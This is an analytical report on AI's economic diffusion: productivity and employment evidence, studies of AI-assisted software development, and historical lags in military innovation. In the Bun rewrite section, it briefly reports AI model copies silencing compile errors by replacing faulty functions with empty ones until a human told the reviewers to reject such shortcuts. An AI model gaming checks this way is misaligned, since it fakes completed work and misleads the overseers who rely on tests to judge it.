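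Light use can explain why so few firms noticed an effect. A study of 5,172 customer-support agents, whose employer gave them an AI assistant in stages, found that they resolved about 15% more issues per hour with it. If 40% of workers use AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week and are 15% more productive during those hours, the average gain across the whole workforce is 0.15 × 0.40 × (1.5/40), or about 0.2%. An executive could hardly detect a change that small among everything else that affects a company over three years.

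However, executives may misjudge how long their staff use AI, and workers' own estimates suggest larger time savings. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, users said AI saved them about 5 to 6% of their working hours, or 1.4% of hours across all workers. People can misjudge how much time they save, and they may spend it on something other than extra output, so the 1.4% figure is closer to an upper estimate of AI's effect on production at the time.

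*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) draws on records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organisations, so it does not rely on people's memory. OpenAI employs three of the five authors and paid the other two as contractors. The paper measures use in output tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces. Total output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that had already adopted the product by June 2025.

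Half of the growth came from the intensive margin, meaning greater use by existing customers. If output started at 1, it rose to 7 in total and to 4 among existing customers, so they supplied 3 of the 6 units of growth. Counting adopters alone would have missed this half. Output among existing customers quadrupled in nine months, or doubled every four and a half months, far faster than the share of firms using AI is rising.

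Token counts measure the amount of text, though, and nobody knows how much useful work each token represents. A newer model that writes longer answers would raise the count even if employees asked the same questions. Usage accelerated in early 2026 among both early and late adopters, which suggests that a change affecting all customers, such as better models, mattered more than each firm's gradual learning. This is some evidence for the fast view of diffusion, because an improved model reaches every existing customer at once, whereas better motors did not help a factory owner who still had an old one.

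In the same records, early-career workers send eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in their firm, while executives send fewer than average. The executives' 1.5 hours may therefore understate how much junior staff use AI. Active users are spread across many jobs, and engineering and technical staff make up only about 11% of them at the average firm. More than half of all active users do some documentation or technical writing with AI.

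Firms that had already invested in organisation were more likely to adopt the product. The median public company that adopted it had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for companies that did not. Adopters had also accumulated more spending per employee on administration and research before they bought it, even after adjusting for other differences. This fits the idea that AI needs complementary investment, but big, well-run companies may be the first to buy any new software.

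Evidence from Europe is similar. In a study of more than 12,000 firms, summarised by Imas, Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average, and that each additional percentage point of investment spent on training added 5.9 percentage points to the gain. Their surveys ran from 2019 to 2024, so much of the AI they cover is older than ChatGPT. In Kenya, a trial that gave small-business owners an AI adviser found no average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who were already doing well gained about 15% and the weakest lost 8 to 10%, which suggests that the effect of access depends heavily on how people use the tool.

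### The building boom came first

Investment has responded to AI much sooner than productivity has. According to 金融界's report on the Federal Reserve paper, companies planned more than $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. The paper forecasts, based on projects announced by May 2026, that data-centre investment will exceed $880 billion a year by the end of 2027, more than 2% of GDP. Shortages could delay this investment, much as shortages of steel and copper delayed wartime production. Delivery times for some gas turbines, which power many of the sites, have risen from two years to more than five.

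By a broader measure, spending has nearly reached that level already. Furman (2026) puts spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*). That is about six times the combined annualised revenue reported for OpenAI and Anthropic, although much of the equipment has other uses. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics calculates that the major AI companies would need about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s to justify sustained spending on the expected scale. He considers it very unlikely that they will earn that much (CBS News, *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*, 2026).

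This spending raises GDP by adding to demand while companies build and equip data centres, even if nobody ever uses the computers. Using AI raises what the economy can supply, because the same workers and machines can produce more. That gain can last after construction slows and the boost to demand fades.

Furman, an economist, uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate only the first effect. He counts spending above its 2015 to 2022 trend. This excess began to climb in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Most of the equipment is imported, and imports do not add to American GDP. Subtracting about one percentage point for them leaves roughly 0.3%, which is also the model's estimate of how much the buildout has raised GDP. Including the extra spending encouraged by rising share prices doubles the effect to about 0.6%. The model suggests that if the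 buildout and the stock-market gains ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year.

Other estimates are higher, mainly because economists count different things. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026) cites a St. Louis Fed study which finds that AI-related investment, including software and research as well as buildings and equipment, added 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Capital Economics puts the contribution for the whole of 2025 at about 0.3 points. Knightley (2026), of the bank ING, attributes about a third of American growth in 2026 to AI and stresses the effect of rising wealth on consumer spending. National accounts have no separate line for AI, so every estimate depends on which categories the economist includes and how much of the equipment they assume is imported.

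The boom may also have displaced other investment. Furman calculates that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Factory construction fell by 22% in a year. AI is unlikely to be the only cause, but higher interest rates and competition for materials and equipment would both reduce other investment.

The cost of memory chips and other inputs to data centres has climbed, and Carollo and colleagues judge the effect large enough to raise headline inflation. For example, 金融界 reports that consumer prices for audio, video, photographic and computing equipment rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year over the previous three years. AP reports that American smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. AI should hold prices down if it eventually makes production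 cheaper, but so far the cost of building the infrastructure has been easier to see.

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that investment in a general-purpose technology usually comes before gains in national productivity. In July 2026 they judged that the American economy was still in a "buildout phase".

### Is AI already raising productivity?

Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who helped develop the J-curve, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the productivity take-off was now visible. A revision had lowered the official payroll count by about 403,000 jobs while output stayed strong, so each hour of work must have produced more. He estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade.

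Two other economists moved towards his view in March. Furman, who had been sceptical, noted that productivity was 2.2% above the Congressional Budget Office's pre-pandemic forecast and agreed that AI might be contributing. Imas added a note at the top of his review saying that the newest data showed signs of gains from AI, although the summary below it still says that such gains have not convincingly appeared in the aggregate statistics.

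Carollo and colleagues disagree, concluding that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup mostly predates generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, and later Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on growth in output per hour in businesses outside farming support their case.

| Period | Labour productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
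| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) reports the November revision that the annual rates come from. The longer averages are from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), and the latest twelve-month rate is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

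The revised figure for productivity growth in 2025 is below Brynjolfsson's 2.7%, though well above the rate of the 2010s. A bigger problem for his argument is that productivity grew faster in 2024, when firms used AI much less. Until mid-2025, fewer than one firm in ten used AI to produce goods or services. If the growth rates under the two Census questions can be combined, the share of firms using AI roughly doubled between September 2024 and July 2026. Productivity growth slowed over about the same period.

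AI could still have contributed to productivity growth. Whatever lifted productivity in 2024 may have faded while AI offset part of the loss. A single year's growth rate is also noisy, and quarterly rates are noisier. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 2.1% in the second quarter, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised up from 1.4%.

Comparing industries is a better test, because productivity should grow faster in those that can use AI most. Soto and colleagues divided the economy into three groups by exposure to AI, with information, finance and professional services in the most exposed group. Productivity appears to have grown faster in that group, but the trends in all three have been fairly consistent over time, so the difference existed before generative AI and cannot be evidence of its effects.

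Direct estimates of AI's contribution to productivity growth vary widely. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI added about 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity growth in 2025. At the high end, Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 executives, whose answers imply that AI raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. If those figures are right, AI could explain at least half of the rise in productivity growth from its earlier norm of 1.5% to 2.3% in 2025.

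There are reasons to discount the executives' figures, which are estimates of AI's effect by people who decided to buy it. The gains executives perceive are also substantially larger than those that appear in revenue. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption at American firms as widespread but shallow, which also makes a large effect in 2025 harder to believe.

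Brynjolfsson believes firms have reached the part of the J-curve where they begin to see returns on their earlier investment, but the theory also implies that official figures should still understate productivity while such investment is growing fast. Furman now describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large", which seems the best reading of the evidence up to late 2026. AI has probably raised American productivity, perhaps by a few tenths of a percentage point a year, but the national figures would look much the same if it hadn't.

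### Young workers' jobs

The strongest claim of an effect on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, all at Stanford. They used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and compared occupations by how much of their work AI can do. By September 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 16% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. In their August 2026 update, the gap for young workers was 19%.

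These are relative declines, so the 16% estimate does not mean that AI eliminated 16% of these jobs. If employment fell by 6% in exposed occupations and rose by 12% elsewhere, the relative decline would also be 16% (0.94/1.12 ≈ 0.84).

The main dispute is about timing. *AI-exposed Jobs Deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank et al., 2026) found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Graduates from 2021 onwards were also entering these occupations at lower rates than earlier graduates. Something else must have started the decline, perhaps the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology companies.

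The Stanford economists answered part of this in a February 2026 note. They compared workers with different exposure to AI within the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm. The gap in that comparison becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They also found that exposed occupations are, if anything, less sensitive to interest rates than others, so rising rates are an unlikely explanation. Imas thinks the models of 2022 were too weak to affect jobs and that the Stanford finding will probably hold up with a starting date closer to 2024. The later date makes AI a more plausible cause of the recent part of the decline, but it also means the raw fall since 2022 overstates AI's effect.

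Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger tracked 62 million workers through their online résumés and reached a similar result by comparing firms. At firms that had advertised for staff to integrate generative AI, junior employment fell relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. The fall came mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Early adopters may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway, so this comparison is not conclusive either.

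Danish data show no such effect. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records for 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. They could rule out changes of more than 2% in average earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not employ fewer early-career workers than other workplaces. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, which suggests that work was starting to change before pay or hours did. Denmark may differ from the United States, and data that end in 2024 would miss most of an effect that began that year.

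The combined evidence makes it more likely than not that AI has reduced hiring of young Americans in the most exposed occupations, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Even a large effect on this group would barely change total employment. If the group made up 1% of all workers, a 16% fall in its employment would lower the total by 0.16%, and by less if some of them found work elsewhere. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed, and expect most of the transition still to come. A New York Fed survey, cited in their paper and reported by 金融界, found that firms were more likely to report retraining workers whose jobs AI might affect than laying them off.

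## Software development, where AI is used most

Software should have one of the shortest lags between AI capability and economic effect of any industry. The work is digital, so AI can do it without new machinery. Developers can test a change in minutes, they can install and repair their own tools, and few laws restrict who may write code. If AI's gains in writing code are slow to reach customers, its gains in most other industries will probably be at least as slow to do so.

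AI companies report that AI now writes much of their code. Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Both figures are self-reported by companies that sell AI coding tools.

AI appears to have raised developers' output by much less than its share of new code would suggest. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new US functions in the programming language Python. The summary published with their data, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), puts the resulting increase in code contributions at only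 3.6%. Developers would probably have written most of those functions without AI.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that have been added to its main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

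The company hit its target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests but includes engineers who produced none, rose 2.31-fold.

Some of that growth might have happened without AI. To isolate AI's part, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues in the same month:

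ln(pull requests) = developer effect + month effect + b₁ × (uses AI) + b₂ × ln(1 + AI-written lines so far) + error

The estimate of b₁ is 0.11, so output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and it kept rising as they used AI more. At the level of use in April 2026, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, and exp(0.38) is 1.46, so developers were producing about 46% more than they would have without AI.

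The 46% is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster, which could make AI use look more valuable than it is. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI give average gains of 14% and 18% over the whole period, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods miss part of an effect that grows with use.

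The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the company was an unusually favourable place to use AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects. Monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Adoption raised output by about 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

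Reviewing this code became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. By these figures, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment.

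Even so, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to merging. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about security flaws or hard-to-maintain code, since those problems can take years to appear.

Review is less of an obstacle in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from AI agents were merged slightly faster than those from humans, perhaps because the agents' pull requests were narrower. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests produced jointly by a human and an AI received no outside review or comment. Skipping review shortens the delay but removes a chance to catch mistakes.

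### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Supervised agents edit and run code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents carry out a whole task alone.

People often adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, which could make the tool look more useful than it is. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because developers in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace. They compared how output changed for the two developers in each pair.

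They also applied the method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on output. Developers who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, had a lasting increase in output of about 23%. Docker may have caused some of that increase, so 23% is a reasonable upper limit on the error from busy periods.

The table shows the increase in each type of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, a repository holds the code for a project, and a release is a packaged version for users. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

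| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The gain shrinks most between lines of code and files, partly because AI tends to write longer code than people do. It also shrinks a lot between pull requests and repositories. A developer must still decide what to build, check that the pieces work together and judge when a version is ready.

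The headline increase of about 180% in commits needs to be read with care because it adds up effects on different groups, developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and developers who adopted agents in 2025. It also gives every developer equal weight. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers but by 62% in the most active quarter, so total output rose by less than the average suggests.

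The figure for releases is even less certain. Most developers had made no releases before adopting AI, so the method had to exclude them. Among the individual supervised tools, only Claude Code had a clear effect on releases, at 29%. The number of releases also doesn't measure what is in them, so a team that still releases once a month but puts twice as many improvements into each version would show no gain.

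### Why more code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, their fitted model gives

increase at the next stage = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The weight on earlier output is 0.75, and the weight on human effort is 0.25. The power of −3 means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, for which the formula gives a 1.54-fold increase in files. Applying the formula four more times gives a 1.09-fold increase in releases, close to the measured 1.10.

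Under these assumptions, even an infinite *A* would increase files only 1.59-fold and releases only 1.09-fold, unless something else changed at the later stages. The close fit is only modest support for the model, because the researchers chose its numbers to match these same results. Agents raised files, commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts from their effect on lines alone. This suggests that agents also help with the later stages, so less of the gain could be lost as AI takes over more of them.

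The length of the lag depends partly on whether gains come from practice, which takes each developer months, or from better models, which reach every user at once. A study by He and colleagues found that gains grew with use, but could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The adopters' gains fell, then levelled off, and rose sharply only when a much better model, Claude Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025. This favours better models as the explanation, although the evidence comes from one group of early adopters.

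### More apps, but no more use

More code has led to more new apps. Apple's App Store gained about 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Monthly additions to Google's Play Store fell for years, then rose from about 42,000 in January 2025 to 60,000 by mid-2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000.

Demirer and colleagues found that total use of new apps was flat or falling in all three stores. They measured use by adding up the downloads, or ratings for Apple apps, that each month's new apps received in their first three months. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

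Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have brought consumers little benefit. That may be too strong, because the number of successful apps can rise even when the share that succeed falls. If 45,000 apps appear in a month and 21% get ratings from at least ten people, about 9,500 reach that threshold. If 80,000 appear and 14% reach it, the number is 11,200. The data also leave out software that businesses write for themselves and improvements to existing apps, which may account for much of the benefit.

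Nobody yet knows why use has not grown. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time and attention for apps than before. In the second case, even excellent AI-written apps would mostly take users from other apps.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

The studies above could not randomly assign AI use. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, did so in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Dubach notes in a blog post that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

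That result now mainly describes the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, including ten from the first. The returning developers finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). The new recruits took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero effect.

METR considers the second trial unreliable and thinks it probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time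 they spent on any one task.

Developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that the tools had improved. But the first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge their own speed, so we can't infer much from their reluctance about the size of the gain.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Some large software projects now take far less time than they used to. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of websites, outside a browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its creator had written it in Zig, a language where programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before a program runs.

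In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that translating Bun's 535,496 lines of code into Rust by hand would have taken a small team a year. In May 2026 he translated the code in 11 days with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, running up to 64 copies of the model at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. The first complete draft had about 16,000 errors that stopped it from compiling, which the copies fixed in parallel. By 14 May the new version passed Bun's full set of tests on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

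Sumner works for Anthropic, and the one-year figure is his guess. But human rewrites often take longer than planned. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that other developers keep adding features to the old program, and the team doing the rewrite then has to add them to the new one, so a nine-month project can take two years. A rewrite that takes 11 days largely avoids this problem.

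Several things made the task unusually suitable for AI. The old program specified what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide on features or consult users. Bun's tests contained about a million checks and were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions. The program consisted of 1,448 files, which many copies of Claude could translate at the same time. Sumner also knew the code extremely well. He spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude and tried the method on three files first.

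Sumner still had to intervene. At one point the copies were undoing each other's work. Later they got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and he had to tell the reviewing copies to reject such shortcuts. On a project with few tests and a less expert supervisor, those empty functions might have gone unnoticed.

The new version took longer to reach users than to write. After merging the code, the team completed 11 rounds of AI security review, according to an extract on skybrian's link blog. On 19 July, more than two months after the Rust version had passed its tests, Willison (2026) found that it was running inside Claude Code on millions of devices but had not yet appeared in a Bun release outside the test channel. A forum post, *The Rustification of Bun*, puts the cost of the rewrite at about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

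### Faster coding at the AI laboratories

AI laboratories have the newest models and expert users, so they should gain sooner than other firms. The research group Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked AI models to estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days produced changes estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

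But coding is only part of a research project. Suppose coding takes 30 days of a 100-day project and becomes ten times faster. The project now takes 70 + 30/10 = 73 days, so the team can finish about 37% more projects a year. If coding took no time, the project would still take 70 days.

A team that sped up in this way would merge about 37% more code, unless it also began to use more code in each project. Anthropic reported a much larger increase, with its contributors merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree. He assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful because the number of lines of code on GitHub has grown much faster than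 the number of commits or releases.

Anthropic's assessment is more cautious. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, as rated by its own models. But it found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. That finding is consistent with a smaller speed-up, such as the 37% in the example. Researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run on scarce chips and interpret the results, which faster coding does little to speed up.

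## How earlier weapons and technologies changed military power

An army may have to wait for the next war to find out whether a new technology works, while a firm can learn this from its sales and costs. An army can also own a weapon for decades without knowing how best to use it. The military translation lag has three parts: the time engineers need to turn an invention into a weapon troops can take into the field, the time commanders need to learn to use it effectively, and the time before effective use wins battles or deters opponents and so changes the balance of power.

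### The tank, 1916 to 1940

In February 1915 a British government committee began work on an armoured vehicle that could cross trenches. The army sent about 50 tanks into battle on the Somme 19 months later, in September 1916, and many broke down before they reached the German lines. In November 1917 more than 400 tanks broke through at Cambrai, but the British could not exploit the gap quickly enough, and German counter-attacks soon recovered much of the ground. Hundreds of tanks led a successful advance at Amiens in August 1918, but only a handful were still fit to fight four days later.

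Over the next two decades engineers built faster and more reliable tanks, while officers argued about whether to spread them among the infantry or concentrate them. Germany, which the peace treaty had forbidden to own tanks, formed its first three armoured divisions in 1935. These divisions combined tanks with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers, and used radio to coordinate the units with each other and with aircraft. In May 1940 German armoured divisions crossed the Meuse and reached the English Channel a week later. France signed an armistice about six weeks after the offensive began.

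In 1940, France and Britain together had more tanks than Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour. But many French tanks also lacked radios, and the French army had assigned a large share of its tanks to support infantry. This organisation contributed to the Allies' defeat, as did their decision to send their best mobile troops into Belgium, away from the main German attack.

Other countries quickly built their own tanks. France had them in battle by April 1917 and Germany by March 1918. Other countries took longer to match the German way of fighting with tanks. The US Army created an armoured force in July 1940. The Soviet Union had broken up its large tank formations in 1939, but it rebuilt them and used them to encircle a German army at Stalingrad in November 1942, two and a half years after the fall of France.

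### The aircraft carrier, 1918 to 1942

A pilot first took off from a ship in 1910, and in September 1918 Britain's Royal Navy completed HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the carrier to show that inventing a technology and exploiting it are different skills. He explains that the Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships and valued carriers mainly for launching planes to spot targets for the battleships. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield, able to attack on its own.

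Both countries had a carrier by 1922, and in 1929 the US Navy rehearsed a surprise carrier attack on the Panama Canal. The long delay that followed was partly due to attachment to battleships, but also to the limits of 1920s planes, which could not reliably sink a battleship at sea. The Royal Navy was also less backward than this account suggests. In November 1940, 21 planes from a British carrier put three Italian battleships out of action in the harbour at Taranto.

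Japan grouped its large carriers into a single force in 1941 and attacked Pearl Harbor with six of them that December. Six months later at Midway, American carrier planes sank four of the six, and Japan lost the initiative in the Pacific. American shipyards, which were expanding for the war, could launch new carriers faster than Japan could replace the ones it had lost.

### The atomic bomb, 1938 to 1945

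Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, a process called fission. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain calculated that a fission bomb might be small enough for an aircraft to carry. In 1942 the US Army took charge of a full-scale project to build one, which cost about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, six years and eight months after the discovery of fission, and Japan announced its surrender within days. Historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender, because the Soviet Union had also just declared war on Japan.

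The table divides the three histories into the same steps. The figures in brackets show the time since the previous step or, in the last row, since the weapon first entered service.

| Step | Tank | Aircraft carrier | Atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention or discovery | 1915 | 1910 | 1938 |
| In the field | 1916 (under 2 years) | 1918 (8 years) | 1945 (7 years) |
| Effective use | 1940 (24 years) | 1941 (23 years) | 1945 (at once) |
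| Changed balance of power | 1940 (6 weeks) | 1942 (6 months) | 1945–49 (up to 4 years) |
| Another country fields its own | France, 1917 (7 months) | US and Japan, 1922 (4 years) | Soviet Union, 1949 (4 years) |

The atomic bomb took about four times as long as the tank to reach the field, but it was faster overall because it skipped the two decades that armies and navies spent learning to use tanks and carriers. Crews dropped it from a modified version of a bomber already in service, and a single unit of about 1,800 people handled the missions. They also didn't need much skill to make it effective. The Nagasaki bomb exploded more than a mile from its aiming point and still devastated the city.

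The atomic bomb's effect on the balance of power is harder to date. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and its monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948. Spies inside the American project helped the Soviet Union test its own bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, 19 years after the first American test.

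War also explains part of the difference in speed. The United States developed the bomb with almost unlimited money, whereas the long delays for tanks and carriers fell mostly in peacetime, when budgets were small and nobody could test new methods against a real enemy. Germany went from its first armoured divisions to victory in France in only five years. The 24 years for the tank are therefore a poor guide to how long an army already at war would need.

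### Adoption-capacity theory

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that whether a state adopts a military innovation, and how fast, depends on how well it can supply the money and organisational change the innovation requires. He calls this adoption capacity. The money required depends on the price of each weapon and on whether its technology has commercial uses. If it does, companies pay for part of the development and spread the technology across borders. An innovation requires the most organisational change when it alters what a military sees as its main job or threatens the status of its leading officers, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

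Nuclear weapons require a lot of money but little reorganisation. The theory predicts that rich states will get such weapons first and pull further ahead. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argues that nuclear programmes have become cheaper as knowledge has spread, which has allowed more states to start them, and that a state can pay for its programme over many years. He also notes that many states able to build the bomb chose to rely on an alliance with the United States instead, which partly explains why nuclear weapons have spread slowly.

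Aircraft carriers demand a lot of money and organizational skill. A navy has to coordinate the ship, its aircraft and the vessels that protect it, and launching and recovering planes at sea is difficult. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China had been working on it for two decades and was only starting to become competent. China commissioned its third carrier in 2025, but the number of ships doesn't measure how well a navy uses them. Most other countries have bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten the US carrier fleet rather than trying to match it.

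The tank seems to fit Horowitz's theory, though it is not one of his main cases. Britain and France could easily afford tanks in the 1930s but found it harder to reorganise their armies around them.

Innovations that require organisations to change can favour newcomers. When the Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, its much more powerful design made older battleships obsolete. Germany gained on Britain because it had fewer of them to replace. Horowitz finds a similar pattern in suicide bombing, which costs little but requires a group to change how it recruits and operates. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not.

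The theory is weakest in how it measures a group's ability to reorganise. Horowitz uses a terrorist group's age, reasoning that organisations grow more rigid as they get older. A critique published by H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international security, argues that size would be a better measure. If researchers judged an organisation's flexibility only after seeing whether it had adopted an innovation, the theory would fit any outcome and so would predict nothing. The theory predicts who will adopt an innovation sooner, but not how many years they will take.

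Horowitz's application of the theory to AI suggests that some military uses will spread much faster than others. He expected software that sorts drone video, the aim of the Pentagon's Project Maven, to be comparatively easy to adopt because it threatens nobody's status. By contrast, the US military stopped funding the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, and he attributes this partly to bureaucratic resistance. Training a model takes expensive computers, but running a finished one costs far less. A state that cannot afford to train an advanced model may still be able to buy, copy or steal one.

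### Electricity in armies and navies

A general-purpose technology is used in almost everything a military does, unlike a tank or a bomb, which has a narrow purpose. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) traces how electricity changed warfare from the 1870s to World War II. Electricity powered searchlights, telegraphs, telephones and radio, and on warships it let one officer aim and fire all the heavy guns together.

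They also argue that electricity raised military power indirectly, by making factories more productive. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year four years later. These figures do not show how much electricity contributed, because British factories electrified later than American ones and wartime budgets alone would have raised output greatly.

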